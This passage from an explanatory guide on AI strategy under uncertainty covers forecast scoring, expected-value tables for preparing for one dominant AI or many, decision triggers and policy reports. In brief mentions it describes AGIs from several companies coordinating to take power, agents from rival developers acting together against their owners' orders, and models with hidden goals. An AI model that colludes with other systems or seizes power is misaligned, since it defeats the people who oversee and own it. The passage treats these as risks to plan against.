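Each entry in the record should contain the event, the threshold, the deadline, the probability and the date of the forecast. Khoja gives a good example in *AI and Its Consequences*, forecasting an 85 percent chance that a frontier AI system would score over 90 percent on a named coding benchmark by the end of August 2026. Anyone could also check Epoch AI's projection of when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, because it included a date and an interval.

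Forecasters usually score such entries with the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 85 percent forecast scores 0.02 if it comes true and 0.72 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the forecaster in the worked example also has to predict each signal. She gave compute a 57.5 percent overall chance of becoming more concentrated, and she can score that prediction after a year. If her average score over several dozen such predictions is worse than 0.25, she has little reason to trust her likelihood ratios.

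## Decide when a changed forecast should change strategy

The forecaster in the worked example got 26, 30 or 50 percent, depending on which signals she counted and how she combined them. These differences matter only if they would change what she does, so she didn't need the calculation if she would do the same thing at 26 percent as at 50.

### Where the best action changes

Suppose she can choose between three strategies. She can prepare for one dominant agent, for instance by working on its goals and on who oversees it. She can build for many poles, by helping agents with different owners to bargain and restrain one another. Or she can hedge with measures that help either way, such as protecting power grids against AI hackers. If p is the probability of one dominant agent, illustrative values are:

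| Strategy | Value if one agent dominates | Value if many poles last | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for one agent | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8p |
| Build for many poles | 1 | 8 | 8 − 7p |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Hedging is best when p is between about 29 and 50 percent. It ties with building at the lower end, where 8 − 7p = 6, and with preparing at the upper end, where 2 + 8p = 6.

| Forecast | Prepare | Build | Hedge |
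|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

She should therefore build at 26 percent and hedge at 30. At 50 percent, preparing and hedging are equally good, and above that, preparing is best. A rise from 30 to 45 percent is larger than one from 26 to 30, but it doesn't change her best choice.

Choosing the wrong option near a switching point also makes little difference. Hedging at 26 percent leaves her only 0.2 worse off, and building at 30 percent leaves her 0.1 worse off, so she doesn't need to work out which of the two forecasts is right. Building at 50 percent would leave her 1.5 worse off.

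Doctors face a similar choice between doing nothing, investigating further and treating at once. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020) tested general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States on imaginary patients. The doctors began to investigate appendicitis at a probability of 52 percent and to treat it at 69 percent. For a bacterial throat infection, the figures were 16 and 88 percent. Most doctors misjudged the probabilities, yet their decisions usually matched the recommendations. A rough probability can be good enough if it falls in the right range, though the researchers suspect the doctors also relied on judgments that had little to do with probability.

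According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a medical test is useful only if its result could change the treatment. The same holds for signals of convergence. The forecaster thought a rising lag only slightly more likely if a singleton is coming (60 percent against 50). Someone who puts the chance of a singleton at 40 percent would move to 44 percent if the lag rose and 35 percent if it didn't. She would hedge in both cases, so the signal is worth nothing to her. It is worth 0.1 to someone at 30 percent, who would drop to 26 percent if the lag didn't rise and switch from hedging to building.

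### Disagreements that aren't about probability

The switching points depend on the values as well as the forecast. If the hedge is worth h instead of 6, it is the best choice when the forecast probability is between (8 − h)/7 and (h − 2)/8. With h at 5.5, that range shrinks to 36 to 44 percent, and below 5.2 the hedge is never the best choice. Two people who both forecast 30 percent can therefore disagree about strategy because one values the hedge less.

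The stakes are another argument for preparing for one dominant agent. A singleton might last forever, so shaping it well could be worth 100 instead of 10. Preparing for one agent then becomes the best choice once p exceeds about 6 percent. Dai gives another reason in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should try to preserve today's laws, because robots that used the same laws among themselves would also respect human property. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep peace with each other. If so, much of the work of building for a multipolar world would be wasted, which is why that strategy scores only 1 when one agent dominates.

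Someone can think multipolar outcomes are neglected without thinking they are more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that a world of many powerful actors could spread biological and cyber weapons and live with a constant risk of takeover attempts. But it argues that the dangers of a single authority get too little attention, including permanently fixed values, ruthless competition for the top position and a single point of failure. It proposes work a funder could support, such as AI assistants that negotiate for their users and software whose parts have only the access they need. If few others fund such work, an extra dollar may achieve more there. Raising the value of building in a multipolar world from 8 to 10 would make it the best choice up to 44 percent. Evans and colleagues warn that policies designed to stop a single dominant mind may target a technology that never exists.

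Several RAND papers favour the middle course. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States neither try to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) nor try to slow it down. It recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt, developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keeping leaders' options open. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly argues for making resilience and risk management core parts of national AI strategy.

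Others look for first steps that will be worthwhile whatever happens. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) calls these "no-regret" steps, and participants in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also looked for some. The label is too strong for a hedge like the one in the table, because she will always regret not choosing another strategy, by 4 points if one agent dominates and by 2 if many poles last. But her greatest possible regret would be larger with the other strategies, at 6 points if she prepared for one agent and 9 if she built for many. Someone who trusts no probability could choose the hedge for that reason.

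Splitting the money evenly between preparing and building would score lower than the hedge. If each half achieved half as much as the full budget would, she would get 5.5 with one agent and 5 with many. The hedge scores 6 only because its measures work in both worlds.

### How published scenarios handle the choice

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) also presents scenarios for centralised and decentralised AI development, eight in all, and draws on interviews with 26 experts. In half of the scenarios, one actor leads the development of AGI, defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In the other half, several actors race closely. Each half covers four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose it, or development stops.

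Pavel and colleagues call centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor, but all four of their outcomes occur both with one leader and with many. A single leader could be American or Chinese, and a close race could end in a coalition of democracies or a second cold war. A government therefore can't tell whether it will benefit just from knowing that development is becoming concentrated. In "The AGI Coup," which they classify as a centralised scenario, a few companies build AGIs that coordinate with one another and take power from everyone else. A response aimed only at the largest company would not address the AGIs built by the others.

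The scenarios were chosen for their possible impact rather than their likelihood, and they have no probabilities attached. Each comes with the assumptions it depends on, so readers can watch for any that fail. One of the few conclusions that apply to every path is that methods for keeping AI safe and aligned with human goals may be necessary.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman give a fuller procedure in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, republished by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether followers can catch up easily, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They recommend that a government test each policy against the world it thinks most likely. It should then check which policies would also work in other worlds,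 which it could reverse, and which would do harm if it had guessed wrong. Intelligence agencies would track the signals and update the odds of each world, and there would be a plan ready for each.

The lag of open-weight models bears directly on their second question. If catching up is hard and China is racing, they think the US government might have to consider something like the Manhattan Project. If catching up is easy, they put more weight on resilience and see little security value in a single national champion, because others would quickly copy whatever it built. But they want to preserve American advantage, and they treat a period in which only the United States has superintelligence as a lead to manage responsibly. Someone who fears any singleton would value that world much less.

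Britain's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives five scenarios, also without likelihoods. It leaves British policy out of all of them so that officials can test how different policies would perform. It forecasts that the market for frontier AI will stay highly concentrated until 2030 while capabilities behind the frontier become cheap and common. A government that accepts this forecast has to oversee a few powerful developers and prepare for misuse by very many people.

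### Acting early, waiting and keeping options open

The clearest evidence may arrive when there is little time left to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a broader version of this problem the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

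Suppose the forecaster puts the probability at 30 percent, and a signal in three years will reveal which outcome is coming. If delay didn't make her strategies less effective, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. In practice, delay will reduce that value. She could pay to preserve more of it, for example by training inspectors, drafting emergency laws or keeping a small team of specialists in each field.

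| Approach | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge now | | 6.0 |
| Wait, with 60% of the value left | 0.6 × 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Pay 1 to keep 90% of the value | 0.9 × 8.6 − 1 | 6.7 |

Waiting without paying beats the hedge only if at least 70 percent of the value survives the delay. Keeping options open is the best choice here, but it depends on getting a warning. If half of the routes to one agent are too sudden to give one, she will sometimes build for many poles just before one agent takes over. The value then falls from 8.6 to 7.25, and the paid option is worth only 5.5, so she should hedge now. People who expect a sudden change therefore have the strongest reason to act before the evidence is clear.

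Waiting also leads to hurried decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imaginary AGI crisis. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have bypassed normal government procedures. Agreeing on a response beforehand would leave less to decide under time pressure.

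### Match the response to what is moving

Development, service provision and control can concentrate separately, so when the overall probability rises, the forecaster has to know which signal raised it before choosing a response.

| What is moving | Responses that fit | A response that could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies hold more of the world's compute | Leases that owners can't cancel at will; public computing capacity; stricter merger reviews | Testing models for hidden goals, because the same companies could still cut off everyone's chips |
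| One developer's unreleased models pull ahead | Confidential reports of internal test scores; outside inspectors; better protection against theft | Subsidising small developers, which may take years to catch up |
| Agents with different owners act together | Separate accounts and communication channels; shared records of incidents; a way to shut down each agent | Breaking up the largest developer, because its successors' agents could still coordinate |

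Some of these responses work against one another. Better protection against theft keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it can extend the leader's advantage over honest rivals. The best response also depends on what caused the trend. Sullivan and Feldman point out that export controls on chips would become almost useless if China caught up by building its own competitive chips, but could still give the United States more time if China caught up by copying American models.

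### Set the trigger before it is needed

A trigger point should allow for the time a response takes:

trigger level = dangerous level − yearly growth × years needed to act

Suppose a government thinks it would be dangerous for one developer to lead every rival by 12 months. If the lead grows by four months a year and a new law takes 18 months, the government has to start work on the law when the lead reaches 12 − 4 × 1.5 = 6 months. If the lead grows by eight months a year, the same calculation gives zero, so the government has to start while the developers are still level.

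The following triggers are proposals, and each could use a different number:

| Who | Indicator | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder | OpenAI's and Anthropic's joint share of operating AI compute, about 18% at the end of 2025 | 30% by the end of 2027 | Move a quarter of new grants to work on access to compute and on who controls the two companies |
| A government | The leader's advantage over its closest rival, including unreleased models | Six months, in two successive generations | Send in inspectors, and require outside approval before the leader automates more of its AI research |
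| A safety researcher | How often agents from rival developers choose the best joint outcome against an owner's orders | 20% of trials on new tasks, but under 5% when the agents have no contact | Spend half of the team's time on monitoring and separating groups of agents |

The government needs the earliest warning because laws are slow to pass and hard to reverse. It also can't use its trigger until developers report their internal results, so it should require those reports now. The funder can change its strategy at the next round of grants and can tolerate a few false alarms.

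Switching strategies also carries a penalty. If the penalty is 0.5, someone who already hedges should start preparing for one agent only if the forecast probability of one agent is above 56 percent, and start building for many only if it is below 21 percent. They should therefore keep hedging if the forecast moves between 26 and 30 percent from one review to the next.

### When the strategy changes the outcome

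The calculations so far assume that the strategy doesn't affect the probability. But suppose a government that puts the probability of one dominant agent at 45 percent prepares for that outcome by merging its leading labs, and the merger raises the probability to 55 percent. Preparing was worth only 5.6 at 45 percent, but it is now worth 2 + 8 × 0.55 = 6.4 and seems better than the hedge because the government has made the danger more likely.

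The values show only how much each strategy helps in each future, not how good that future would be. If a strategy shifts the probability by 10 percentage points, the comparison must also include a tenth of the difference in value between the two futures. If the multipolar world is better by more than 4 points, that loss outweighs the 0.4 advantage of merging the labs, and the government should hedge instead.

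Even mistaken expectations about AI can lead to conflict. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rivals might attack first if they believed that one project was about to take over. In one of Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, China fears that it will fall permanently behind in AI and threatens to take Taiwan by force. They compare its position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, and note that beliefs about AGI could cause such a conflict whatever AGI can actually do. A RAND model of the AGI race suggests that competitors will still have reasons to speed up until they find ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

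Fear of concentration can also make AI more multipolar. Chatham House describes governments that want their own AI industries because they no longer trust foreign suppliers, even if the domestic products cost more or are less mature. A widely believed forecast that two companies will control most of the world's AI could therefore make that outcome less likely.

Later readings of an indicator have to account for actions taken in response to earlier ones. When someone acts on a trigger, they should write down what they expect the indicator to do with the action and without it. Suppose a funder expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 33 percent of operating compute without public computing centres and 27 percent with them. If governments build the centres and the share is 27 percent, the policy may well have worked, but the reading is poor evidence that concentration would have stopped by itself.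 If the share climbs again after the subsidies end, the extra competition depended on public money, and anyone who expects it to last must also expect governments to keep paying.
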